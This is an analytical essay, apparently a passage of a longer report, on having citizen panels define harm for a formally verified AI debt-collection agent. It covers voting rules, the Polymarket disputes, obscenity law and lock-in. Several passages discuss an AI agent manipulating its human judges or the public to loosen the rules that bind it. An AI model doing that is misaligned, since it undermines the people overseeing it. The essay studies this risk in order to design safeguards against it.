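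The calculation is also difficult because experiments cannot in general measure an effect along a chosen path over more than one time step. The designer therefore needs a simulation or further assumptions, in addition to a correct causal diagram.

The lender also cannot protect debtors in the same way. The agent's job is to change their minds about paying, so cutting the path from messages to debtors' reactions would leave it with nothing to do. The panel still has to judge whether the agent is persuading debtors or manipulating them.

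An easier option is to train the agent to optimize only for the result of its next message, so that it has no incentive to spend a year making its judges more lenient. This prevents slow campaigns, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that some bad influence is rewarded immediately. Their example is clickbait, which a longer horizon would discourage because readers eventually lose trust.

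### Whether any baseline is neutral

Most of these remedies compare the panel's views with a baseline, either its views at the start or the views it would have reached without the agent. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI system whose actions can change people's preferences. Each objective either led to undesirable influence in some cases or was so cautious that it often left the system unable to act.

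The main example is Bob, whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but once converted he rates each further step at +100. If the system counts his opinion at each moment, the total for converting him is positive by the third step. If it counts only his initial opinion, it leaves him alone. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule makes the system keep him one and push him back whenever he begins to have doubts. A panel fixed in the past has the same defect, since it cannot learn.

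Using the views people would have reached without the system is less neutral than it sounds, because somebody has to decide what "without the system" means. If the lender switched the agent off, it might hire a call centre, whose staff would also influence people, or it might stop contacting debtors altogether. These alternatives would produce different panels. If several lenders use agents, the baseline for testing one lender's agent still includes all the others, so ten agents could each have a negligible effect by that test while together changing what the whole country regards as a threat.

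A baseline without the agent also excludes good influence. Suppose the agent tells debtors about a legal right to pause their payments, and panellists who hear about it begin to condemn messages that ignore this right. The agent caused this change in attitudes, but most people would call it learning. Carroll and colleagues observe that one can retell a story like Bob's so that the influence seems desirable, without changing the mathematics. A verifier that used only the mathematics could not distinguish the two stories.

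Their most cautious objective allows an action policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might come to have. A lender could borrow the idea by treating a message as harmless only if both the sitting panel and a panel from the agent-free towns would clear it. The agent's influence could then make the rules stricter but never looser. This is probably the best of these options for a debt agent, which can fall back on bland reminders. But it favours inaction, and if the agent's work gave people a good reason to drop an old objection, the second panel would keep the objection in force.

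### Contracts that pay out on a vote

Some financial contracts already depend on the verdict of a group of people. On Polymarket, traders bet on real events, and a program pays the winners automatically. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), somebody proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days, the outcome stands. Disputes go to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. DL News reports that ballots stay secret until polling ends, and that voters on the losing side pay a penalty. The penalty discourages obvious falsehoods, but it also encourages people to vote with the majority even when the majority is wrong.

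In March 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal that Donald Trump had proposed. Traders had spent $7 million on it, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. The market resolved to "yes" although the two sides had reached no agreement. When somebody challenged the result, a large token holder cast a substantial block of "yes" votes, and the result stood. Polymarket acknowledged that its users had not expected this outcome, but gave no refunds.

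Another market that summer concerned whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first resolved to "yes" on 1 July, which led to a dispute and claims of manipulation, and then to "no", which led to more such claims.

In both cases, the complaints were about the voters, not the code. A proof that the program pays whoever wins the vote would have been correct, but it would not have helped the traders who lost.

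The system's defence is that buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than anyone could gain from it. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, found that the five largest UMA wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the largest 13 held over 65%, enough to pass a result without buying more tokens. According to the survey, if a successful attack lowers the token's price, the next attack becomes cheaper. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion between token holders and bettors.

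UMA changed its rules in August 2025. Under the proposal in Poettcker's *UMIP-189* (2025), Polymarket manages its own version of the contract, but disputes still go to the token holders. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that only approved users may now propose outcomes. In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025).

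That is a real improvement because fewer disputes means fewer votes. But it doesn't change who decides the remaining disputes, and one critic quoted by the Polymarket Guide said the problem was checking proposals, not making them. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that in June 2026 a $345 million market on peace with Iran was stuck in a dispute over the word "permanent". A lawsuit the following month alleged that the process was open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). Token holders were still deciding disputes that autumn (*Whether Is Not When*, 2026).

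The debt panel guards against influence through money better than this system does, because each member has one vote, nobody can buy a seat, and the lender can exclude people who would profit from a verdict. But these rules do not stop an agent from changing the views of panellists who have nothing to gain and believe they are judging independently.

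## How the choice of panel and voting rule changes the verdict

A panel's verdict on a message can depend on who its members are, what question they answer and how their votes are combined, even when nobody has influenced them. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats these as three separate decisions: whose views count, how to measure them, and how to merge them into one. Baum argues that designers must make all three before the system runs, because society has no single view to discover and an AI system can't ask the public how to decide without already having a rule for whose answers count.

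Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should base these decisions on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one choice. The theory helps most with the third decision and less with the lender's choice of its fifteen panellists.

### Who gets a seat

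Suppose 80% of people who have been in serious debt would condemn a message, and 30% of everybody else would. A panel of 3 people who have been in serious debt and 12 who have not will condemn it by majority vote about 19% of the time. With 10 who have and 5 who have not, that rises to 89%. Choosing members by lottery would tend to produce the first panel if a fifth of adults have been in serious debt, and a lender that reserved most seats for the people its agent writes to would get the second.

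Gordon and colleagues tested this kind of choice in their jury learning study. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries that would decide whether comments were toxic. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries implicit in a large existing dataset. The second ratio is probably so high because the dataset had very few non-binary annotators. The change of jurors altered 14% of the simulated verdicts. The other 86% stayed the same, which suggests that many comments are easy enough that almost any jury would classify them the same way.

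Classifiers are usually scored against the majority label, which hides the hard cases by treating people who disagreed as mistaken. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier that scores 0.95 by this method, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Its score falls to 0.73 when the labels of people outside the majority also count. A lender that reports how well its predictive model matches the panel's majority could have the same gap without noticing it.

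*DICES Dataset* (2023) preserves the disagreement by collecting many safety ratings of each chatbot conversation and storing them as distributions instead of a single label. It also records the raters' ethnicity, age and gender. Researchers can then apply different voting rules to the same ratings. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant study how such rules affect safety labels from demographically diverse raters, where they see no clear ground truth. If the debt lender kept individual votes in this form, an auditor could recompute a verdict for a differently composed panel. Gordon and colleagues' system can also find the smallest change in a jury's make-up that would reverse its decision, which would be useful to print beside every close verdict.

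None of this shows which panel is right. People who have been in debt may know things that others don't, such as how a phrase reads to someone who has been avoiding the post for a month. They may also gain from strict verdicts, which other borrowers could pay for through higher interest. It may make sense to reserve seats for debtors when the question is mostly factual, such as whether a phrase frightens people, and to use a representative panel when the question is how much distress a lender should be allowed to cause. Gordon and colleagues' system can change its jury by topic in this way, but whoever sorts the questions then has a good deal of control over the verdicts.

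### What the panel is asked

Under the lender's clause, panellists judge whether a message is harmful to its recipient. If they were asked instead whether the lender should be allowed to send it, they might weigh the harm against the lender's right to its money. A panellist could easily judge a message harmful and still think the lender should be allowed to send it.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the points in the development of an AI system at which the public could have a say. The first is whether to use AI for the task at all. A panel that judges messages one at a time is never asked this. All fifteen members might think that no machine should negotiate with people in debt and still find each message harmless.

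The panel could also report its own reactions or estimate somebody else's. American obscenity law asks jurors to do the second.

### Community standards in obscenity law

In *Miller v. California* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that a work is obscene if it meets three conditions: the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex; it shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that a law specifically defines; and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The first two conditions depend on community standards, which the jury determines. A juror who finds a film disgusting should still acquit if the average person in the community would not find it disgusting. The jury is in effect predicting the community's judgment, and courts seldom check its predictions with a survey.

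The Court soon had to limit what juries could do with the test. A Georgia jury had convicted a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Court overturned the conviction and held that juries do not have unbridled discretion to decide what is patently offensive. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), it held that community standards do not decide the third part of the test, because a book's literary value does not depend on how many people in a particular town accept it. The result resembles a harm predicate whose formal text settles some clear cases and leaves the rest to the panel.

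The *Miller* Court thought it unrealistic to make people in Maine or Mississippi accept what Las Vegas or New York would tolerate, so it let standards differ by place. That worked for a publisher who could choose where to mail brochures, but a website reaches every town at once, so the strictest town could in effect set the rule for all of them. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), the Court held that relying on community standards did not by itself make a law to protect children online unconstitutional, but several justices worried about applying local standards to the internet. A federal appeals court in the west called for a national standard for online obscenity in *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), and one in the south-east declined to follow it the next year in *United States v. Little*.

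A debt agent has an easier problem than a website, because it has each debtor's address. The lender could put the town into the context c and ask a local panel. But in obscenity law, "the community" is still ambiguous after decades of litigation by people with a strong incentive to define it. A specification that mentions "the public" would need to define which public it means before anyone could evaluate H.

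There is also an objection to the whole practice. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), a case about a protest outside a school, the Supreme Court wrote that a vague law "impermissibly delegates basic policy matters to policemen, judges, and juries", who then settle them case by case. Such a law gives people no fair warning and invites arbitrary enforcement. (The Court nevertheless upheld the city's ban on noisy disturbances near schools, since the context made its meaning clear enough.)

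The complaint about warning is weak against the lender's clause, because the agent can ask before it sends a message, and a refusal means a discarded message rather than a prison sentence. Arbitrariness is harder to dismiss. If one panel clears a message and another condemns it, two debtors in the same position get different protection, and no legislature has chosen that difference. Courts reduce this problem by following precedent. *Adoption*, a page on the AI & Democracy Foundation's work, describes research into whether a similar "case law" approach could connect public deliberation to AI systems. Panels that had to give reasons and explain departures from earlier verdicts would probably be more consistent, but slower.

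### When majorities contradict a definition

So far the panel has answered one question per message. Suppose the lender wants reasons as well, and adds a definition to the specification: a message is harmful exactly when it sets back the recipient's interests and the recipient has not validly consented. This is close to the view of the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined harm as a wrongful setback to interests. Write S for "setback to interests" and N for "no valid consent". The solver may then use

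H(m, c) = 1 if and only if S(m, c) = 1 and N(m, c) = 1

Three panellists consider the message offering a repayment plan that the debtor can keep up only by leaving the heating off. The first thinks a cold flat is a setback and that the debtor agreed under pressure. The second agrees that it is a setback but thinks the debtor chose freely. The third thinks that a few cool months are no real setback, but that an agreement made late on a Friday night is not valid consent.

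| | Setback to interests? | No valid consent? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member applies the definition correctly, yet the three majority verdicts together contradict it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars noticed it earlier in courts with several judges, where one majority can find that there was a contract, another that the defendant broke it, and a third that the defendant owes nothing.

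With these three verdicts and the definition on record, the solver would pass any agent, as it does whenever a verdict contradicts an axiom. A consistency check would catch the problem, but the lender would still have to decide which of the three to drop.

This can happen often. Suppose each member of a panel of 15 has a 65% chance of seeing a setback in a certain kind of message and, independently, a 65% chance of finding no valid consent. Each member then has about a 42% chance of finding both, and therefore harm. If the panel votes on the two parts and the lender derives the answer, the message counts as harmful 79% of the time. If the panel votes on harm directly, it counts as harmful 27% of the time. In 52% of cases, the same people with the same opinions give opposite verdicts under the two rules. A larger panel makes disagreement between the rules more common, even though larger panels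 are more accurate under the jury theorem's conditions. With 101 members, the two rules disagree about 94% of the time.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no voting rule can accept every consistent set of opinions from the members, treat the members equally, decide each question by the same method from the votes on that question alone, and always return a complete and consistent set of verdicts. Each remedy for this problem gives up one of these conditions.

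Voting on the parts and deriving the conclusion keeps the verdict consistent with the definition. It also lets an auditor inspect the reasons, and the solver can reuse a verdict about consent elsewhere. However, the panel judges the heating plan harmful although two of its three members think it harmless. Members who care mainly about the result also have a motive to misreport their views on the parts. For instance, the second member could deny that a cold flat is a setback, and the panel would then clear the plan.

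If the panel votes only on harm, the verdict follows the members' overall judgment, but the lender must delete the definition from the proof, along with everything the solver derived from it.

A third option is to record a verdict only when more than two-thirds of the members support it. The recorded verdicts cannot contradict the definition. If "setback", "no valid consent" and "no harm" each had the support of more than two-thirds of the panel, at least one member must have given all three answers, which no consistent member would do. A panel of 15 needs 11 votes to record a verdict, so it will often record none. If a missing verdict is treated as a verdict of harm, the agent cannot send some messages that most members would have cleared.

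The lender could also look for the consistent set of answers that differs least from the members' votes. In the example, three sets tie for closest, and the plan counts as harmful in only one of them.

For a debt agent, having the panel vote on each part of the lender's definition of harm seems best if the lender trusts that definition, because structured verdicts are more useful in a proof. But if the lender appointed a panel because nobody could write a good definition, it would be strange to let a definition overrule the panel. The lender should then ask the panel only whether an action is harmful, even though that verdict is less useful in a proof.

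### Letting a minority block a message

A simple majority can also approve a message that a few members find appalling. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules for collective consent. These rules decide which options a society finds acceptable when any number may pass. Each voter ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. The paper gives three reasons for a group to withhold consent from an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a decisively better option is available.

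The second reason leads to a rule called the disapproval veto core. A coalition can block an option if all its members find the option unacceptable and all of them rank a large enough share of the other options above it. For a coalition of s voters out of n, that share must exceed 1 − s/n.

Suppose the debt panel ranks 20 draft messages to one debtor, and three of the fifteen members have been in debt themselves. Because the three are a fifth of the panel, together they can block any draft that they all reject and all place below more than 80% of the list, which here means in their bottom three. They can do this even if the other twelve members like the draft.

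This rule protects minorities but can pass options that almost nobody accepts, because objectors who disagree about the rest of the list may never form a coalition. Adding an objector to the panel can also get a message cleared. On a list of 100 drafts, for example, the three could block one that they all reject and rank below the same 81 others. If a sixteenth member joins who also rejects it but ranks it mid-list, the three fall from 20% of the panel to under 19%. They then need to agree on 82 drafts they prefer to it, so their veto fails.

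Dong and colleagues' preferred variant, the approval-weighted veto core, fixes both faults by comparing the coalition's size with the number of people who approve of the option. If twelve members approve of a draft, the three can block it if it ranks among their bottom four, and if only nine approve, they can block it if it ranks among their bottom six. If more members reject the draft than approve of it, the objectors can always block it.

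The voting rules give different verdicts on real votes from CoVal, a dataset in which people rank four AI-written answers to an ethical prompt and can flag any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of its 319 cases, a majority threshold passed at least one answer that a minority could have blocked with no more than its proportional share of veto power. In 52 cases, the plain veto core passed an answer that fewer than half the voters approved. The weighted veto core did neither. The simulations assume that people vote honestly, and Dong and colleagues leave strategic voting for later work.

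This protection doesn't fit easily into a harm predicate, because H(m, c) depends on a message and its context, while a veto depends on what else is on the list. Anyone who controls the list can weaken the veto by adding bad drafts. If the agent adds 80 even worse drafts to the original 20, the draft that the three objectors hated most ranks above four-fifths of the list, and they can no longer block it.

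Dong and colleagues prove that a voting rule must be a threshold rule, which passes an option when enough people accept it, if the rule meets four conditions. It must judge each option only by people's opinions of that option, count all voters equally, treat identical options alike, and never penalise an option for gaining an approval. So a lender that wants H to depend on the message and context alone, and accepts the other conditions, can choose only the threshold. Requiring 13 approvals out of 15 would let any three members block a message, whether or not they share a grievance. The alternative is to have the panel rank a fixed list of templates before deployment, so that the agent cannot add to it.

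The third reason for withholding consent is the least suited to defining harm. If the panel unanimously accepts one option, Dong and colleagues' strictest rules exclude every option that anybody rejects. All fifteen members would presumably accept a bland reminder, so these rules would leave the debt agent with little else to send. A message doesn't become harmful because a blander one exists, though choosing the least objectionable message is a sensible policy.

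### Voting on how much risk to accept

The guarantee also contains a number, ε, which is the highest probability of a harmful message that the lender may tolerate. Companies that build the most advanced AI systems already publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the companies set these thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and the thresholds differ widely, even in which risks they cover.

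A panel could vote on ε instead. Suppose five members would tolerate a yearly risk of 0.01%, five 0.1% and five 1%. The average is 0.37% and the median is 0.1%. If one of the last five asks for 100% to pull the result up, the average rises to about 7%, but the median stays at 0.1%. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based procedures for numerical thresholds because they limit the influence of extreme answers and strategic voting. If each member has a favourite value and likes others less the further they are from it, no member can move the median closer to that favourite by lying.

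The median works less well when there are several linked numbers. Suppose three members each want to allow a total risk of 1%, divided among threats, unaffordable plans and breaches of privacy:

| | Threats | Unaffordable plans | Breaches of privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 1% |
| Second member | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Third member | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
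| Median | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The medians add up to more risk than any member would accept. This is the discursive dilemma again, with percentages instead of yes-or-no judgments. The lender could have the panel vote first on the total and then on how to divide it, using a rule designed for splitting a fixed budget.

A single probability may also be too crude. Nuclear and aviation regulators use risk curves, which show how often people will tolerate accidents of each size, from one death to hundreds. ARIA, the British research agency, has asked for ways to involve the public in drawing up such curves for AI. A lender's curve might allow one upsetting message a week but a mass mailing of threats only once in a thousand years.

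### ARIA's projects on public deliberation

ARIA made this request in an October 2024 call for proposals, under the same Safeguarded AI programme that funds work on formal guarantees. The call offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA asked how a representative group of people could deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk, and which voting or bargaining methods could handle differences that discussion can't resolve. It intended the answers to feed into the programme's technical tools, for example as algorithms that the software for writing specifications could use. A second phase, worth £1 million, would evaluate the effects on society, with a call for proposals expected around late 2026.

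ARIA funded six teams, two of which work directly on the questions a debt panel raises. Markus Brill leads a project on aggregating safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on deliberative specifications. The other four teams cover AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify an AI system's safety without exposing private data.

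Brill's project supported the paper by Dong and colleagues on collective consent, so it had produced usable theory by September 2026. The paper tests its rules on existing surveys and elections but does not connect them to a verifier. Ovadya's project is closer to what the lender would need. The foundation says in *Adoption* that it designs and coordinates deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications, but the page presents no finished specification. There does not yet seem to be a worked example of a public panel whose conclusions ended up in a machine-checked proof, and one would help the field more than another voting rule.

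Meanwhile, the programme around these projects changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director at the time, David Dalrymple, explained that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. The agency cancelled a planned £18 million award for machine-learning research and moved the money to mathematical tools. In its new programme thesis of May 2026, ARIA considers it less likely than before that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers", and aims to make society more resilient instead.

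ARIA's stated plans still included deliberation after the change. ARIA said that contracts, funding and objectives in the tooling area, which includes the six teams, would stay the same. The new thesis still lists gathering and combining people's preferences among its aims, and expresses the hope that specifications will be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". But the new money has gone to other work. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, five times the planned budget for both phases of the social research. In early December 2026, its only open call was for cybersecurity. It listed the call for social research as archived, and there was no sign of the second phase.

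ARIA's way of spending the money is reasonable if AI is moving as fast as the agency thinks. It also means that the programme will mostly test specifications that people hardly disagree about and that don't need a citizens' panel, such as a requirement that a firewall keep attackers out.

### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and Meta have already asked the public how their AI models should behave. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's community forums as initial steps towards democratic control.

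In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. Participants cast 38,252 votes on short statements and added 1,127 statements of their own. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their patterns of opinion, and the organisers favoured statements with support in both, which gave the smaller group some power to block statements. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The company trained one small model on each list, and the two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

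In an exercise published in August 2025, OpenAI had over 1,000 people around the world rank four possible answers to each of a set of contentious prompts and explain their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the document, staff drafted changes, adopted some and put others aside.

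The companies answered Baum's questions differently. Anthropic consulted people in one country, and OpenAI consulted people in many. Anthropic asked about general principles, which people can endorse without noticing what follows from them, while OpenAI asked about particular answers, as the debt lender does. Anthropic's method of combining votes was more explicit, but it worked partly by leaving out what divided people. A constitution can omit a disputed point, but a harm predicate has to return 1 or 0 for the truthful message about court even if the public is deeply divided over it.

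In both exercises, staff also turned the public's answers into the final text and could reject what they did not like. The lender's clause would give its panel more power, because the panel's verdict would directly determine what the agent may send.

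## Whether lock-in moves from the definition to the procedure

If the lender keeps its clause for 30 years, a panel will still be deciding in 2056 what the agent may send. People's views about debt will probably change by then, but a definition of harm written in 2026 would not, a problem one could call content lock-in. Deferring to a panel is supposed to avoid this, but may instead produce procedural lock-in, in which people can no longer change who judges, what question the judges answer or how their votes combine.

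### Three views of what deferral does

On one view, lock-in only moves from the definition to the procedure, because the rules for choosing judges largely determine their judgments. Reserving seats for people who have been in debt can reverse a verdict, so whoever sets the rules in 2026 settles much of what the panel will decide in 2056. Procedures also get harder to change as people build around them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how organisations redesign their work around an AI system's outputs, train staff to use it, and add technology that assumes it will keep running. When they need a successor, they find it easier to adapt the old design than to start again. A lender with software for drawing panels and 20 years of verdicts in one format would have similar reasons to keep its rules, even if it were free to change them.

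Others would say that lock-in shrinks, because fixed rules can produce changing verdicts. English juries around 1800 often valued stolen goods just below the sum that carried the death penalty, years before Parliament changed the law. A debt panel could likewise start to condemn a phrase that people had come to find cruel. People who disagree about particular verdicts may also still agree on how to decide future ones, if they are uncertain what position they will be in. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) takes this argument from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. Someone who in ten years might be in debt or own shares in a bank has a reason to want a fair panel. But the lender knows which side it will be on, so the argument supports rules chosen by the public more than rules chosen by the lender.

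On the most pessimistic view, deferral makes lock-in worse by hiding it. A debt charity can read a written definition, find the clause that permits a cruel message, and campaign against it. With a panel, the charity sees only verdicts, each apparently the free judgment of fifteen ordinary people. The bias may lie in the briefing papers, or in a register that leaves out people who move house often. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that by 2050, systems locked into the values of 2026 will work against what people want by then. That is speculative, but if it happened under a written definition, people could at least point to the old values in the text. A lender with a panel could answer every complaint by saying that members of the public had approved the message.

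Better records would make some of this power visible. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a country such as Denmark to keep revising the constitution of a national AI model. If people still disagree after deliberating, and the disagreement follows social position, the constitution keeps the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing. The same body drafts both, since a separate body might write the minority's version badly. If one group's position is in the minority in every edition, auditors can see that something may be wrong. A lender could similarly publish the reasons of outvoted panellists.

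### The debt agent from 2026 to 2056

Suppose opinion changes in three ways over the 30 years. By 2040, most people have stopped objecting to veiled threats. By 2045, most people consider it exploitative to offer a repayment plan after ten at night. By 2050, most people think a lender should also be held responsible for harm to a debtor's children, although the clause covers only harm to the recipient.

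The table compares four versions of the specification. All four need a new proof when the agent or the world model changes, so the last column lists only other reasons for needing one.

| | Changes of opinion it registers | Who could capture it | When the lender must redo the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | None | Whoever drafts it in 2026 | When somebody rewrites the text |
| The 2026 panel's recorded views | None | The organisers in 2026, then whoever maintains the predictive model | When the predictive model changes |
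| Panel redrawn yearly under fixed rules | New views about harm to recipients | Whoever runs the draw and writes the case files, or agents that shift public opinion | Every year |
| Panel that may amend its own rules | Also new views about who should judge, and what | Any group that wins enough seats to amend the rules | Every year, and after some amendments |

The fixed text still allows late-night offers in 2056, but everyone can see that it does. It also still forbids any veiled threat its drafters thought to forbid.

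The recorded views of the 2026 panel are just as fixed, and a model has to predict how the panel would have judged new messages. Nobody can check those predictions against the people of 2026, so someone who retrained the model in 2045 could make it more lenient without any panellist noticing. The pessimistic view seems right for this version.

The yearly panel picks up the new objection to late-night offers. It also picks up the tolerance of veiled threats, because it can't tell moral progress from decline. It misses the change about children because nobody asks it about them. Some of the changes it registers are only noise. If a steady 60% of adults would find a message harmful, two randomly drawn panels of 15 will give opposite verdicts on it about a third of the time. With panels of 101, that falls to about 4%.

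A panel that may amend its own rules can add children to the question, but it can also abolish the yearly draw. Suppose a fifth of adults would vote to let the lender choose all future panellists, and eight votes out of 15 are enough to change the rules. A random panel has only a 0.4% chance of containing at least eight such people, but the chance that this happens at least once in 30 yearly panels is 12%. Debtors would face one year of lenient verdicts from such a panel under fixed rules, but could face them in every later year too if the panel can change the rules. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) calls a similar process "lock-in escape velocity", in which a group that can entrench itself for a short period uses that period to entrench itself for longer.

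Requiring 11 votes for an amendment would lower the chance of capture over the 30 years to about 0.04%, but a reform that 60% of adults support would then pass only 22% of the time in any given year. A better safeguard is to keep the threshold at eight votes and require the next year's panel to confirm the change. The chance of capture would then be about 0.05%, and the same reform would pass 62% of the time. Neither safeguard helps much if the agents have persuaded half the public to trust lenders.

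Beltoft and colleagues simulated capture on a larger scale. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens propose provisions for a constitution and a committee of 50 decides which to adopt. Developers, who are honest by assumption, hold half the seats, and citizens drawn by lottery hold the rest. When malicious citizens proposed harmful provisions, the process remained reliable until more than 55% of all citizens were malicious. The developers' seats provided most of this protection. With at least 75% of citizens malicious and a mixture of attacks, the median share of harmless provisions in the constitution was 100% when developers held three-quarters of the seats, 58% when they held half, and zero when they held a quarter.

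Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that trusted seats reduce citizens' power. On a debt panel, the lender's staff would take the developers' role, and they have the most to gain from lenient verdicts. A debt charity or a court might fill the trusted seats better, though the result still depends on the people in those seats staying honest. The simulation drew its committee only once, so it doesn't show how well a yearly draw would limit the damage.

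Committees can also fail to register change because they are too busy. Even with no malicious citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting for the simulated committee after 100 rounds. Malicious citizens could make this backlog much worse by disputing every provision they reviewed.

So each of the three views fits a different version of the procedure. Lock-in gets worse when the lender relies on the 2026 panel's records. It shrinks when the lender redraws the panel every year, although what remains moves into the rules and the wording of the question. Letting the panel amend its rules reduces the remaining lock-in too, but creates a small chance that somebody locks in everything at once.

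### How long a certificate lasts

Suppose that in 2026 the verifier uses a set A of recorded verdicts as premises to prove that the agent sends no message the panel would condemn. If the 2027 panel condemns a message that A lists as harmless, the new H no longer agrees with A and the certificate lapses. The opposite change usually does no damage, since an agent that avoids a message remains safe if the panel later decides the message was harmless.

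The lender can make the certificate last longer by basing the proof on verdicts that few people would dispute. Suppose the proof relies on ten "harmless" verdicts about messages that 40% of adults would condemn. If the verdicts are independent, a new panel of 15 has a 91% chance of reversing at least one of them, even if nobody has changed their mind. A proof that relies on 400 verdicts about messages that only 10% would condemn has about a 1.3% chance of lapsing this way, so it will probably last until opinion changes.

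A lapse also doesn't have to stop the agent. A filter can block a message newly judged harmful the same day and send a bland reminder instead. If the old proof covered every conversation the agent could have, including ones with that reminder, the remaining messages are still safe.

The lender might prefer a certificate that never expires, which would have to hold for every H that any future panel could produce under the rules. If those rules let a panel return any verdict, only an agent that asks the panel before sending each message can pass. Its certificate will still be valid in 2056, but it establishes only that the agent sends what the sitting panel has cleared, even if that includes veiled threats.

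If the agent didn't ask, it would have to stick to messages that no future panel would condemn. Suppose each year's panel condemns 2% of the message templates that earlier panels cleared. After 30 years, 55% of the original templates would remain. But nobody in 2026 knows which 55%, so to be safe the lender would have to give up many more than the 45% that would be condemned.

A certificate proved for this year's verdicts therefore guarantees more about the agent's messages than one proved for all permitted verdicts, but it doesn't last as long. The lender can combine the two by writing into the text a few limits that no panel may relax, such as the rule against demanding more than the recipient owes. The proof that the agent respects those limits would be permanent, and the lender would renew the rest of the certificate every year.

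Beltoft and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for constitutions, with commitments based on human rights relatively fixed and everything else open to revision. In their simulation, though, a fifth of newly settled provisions join a permanent core that nobody can contest, and these can include harmful ones that the committee adopted by mistake. Because of this risk, the permanent part of a debt specification should probably be very short.

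### A rule that replaces itself

Letting a panel amend its rules raises a logical puzzle that the Danish jurist Alf Ross published in 1969. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, simplifies it to a constitution with one amending clause, under which an amendment is valid if and only if it meets a certain condition. Suppose the debt panel's clause requires 11 votes, and in 2035 twelve members vote to lower the number to eight. The reasoning would be:

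1. A change to the rules is valid if and only if at least 11 members vote for it.
2. Twelve members voted for the new clause.
3. So the new clause is valid, and a change is valid if and only if at least eight members vote for it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, because the two clauses disagree about a change that gets nine votes. A valid deduction from consistent premises cannot contradict any of them. Ross concluded that a clause cannot authorise its own replacement, and that an unwritten higher rule, which nothing can change, must authorise it instead.

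Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, accepts that self-amendment is contradictory but denies that this matters to law. Of the 50 American states, 47 have used an amending clause to change that same clause, and lawyers hardly find this controversial. Suber argues that a new clause is law because people and officials accept it, and they may accept something illogical. If every valid rule needed an earlier, higher rule to authorise it, no legal system could ever have started. Because law depends on acceptance, Suber also thinks that rules declared unchangeable fail in practice. Later generations repeal them, and the courts usually approve.

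A verifier cannot be so relaxed, since contradictory premises would let any agent pass. The lender can avoid the contradiction by storing the panel's current rules as data and adding one line to the specification:

Tomorrow's rules are today's rules, with any change that is valid under today's rules.

The old clause then applies in 2035 and the new one in 2036, so they never conflict. But the added line is the kind of higher rule Ross had in mind, and the panel cannot change it by vote. Suber considers Ross's rule a fiction in law, though a formal specification has to contain something like it. Some procedural lock-in therefore remains in the formal text, whatever the panel amends. This lock-in matters little as long as people outside can replace the whole specification, as they replace constitutions.

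### Who chooses the first judges

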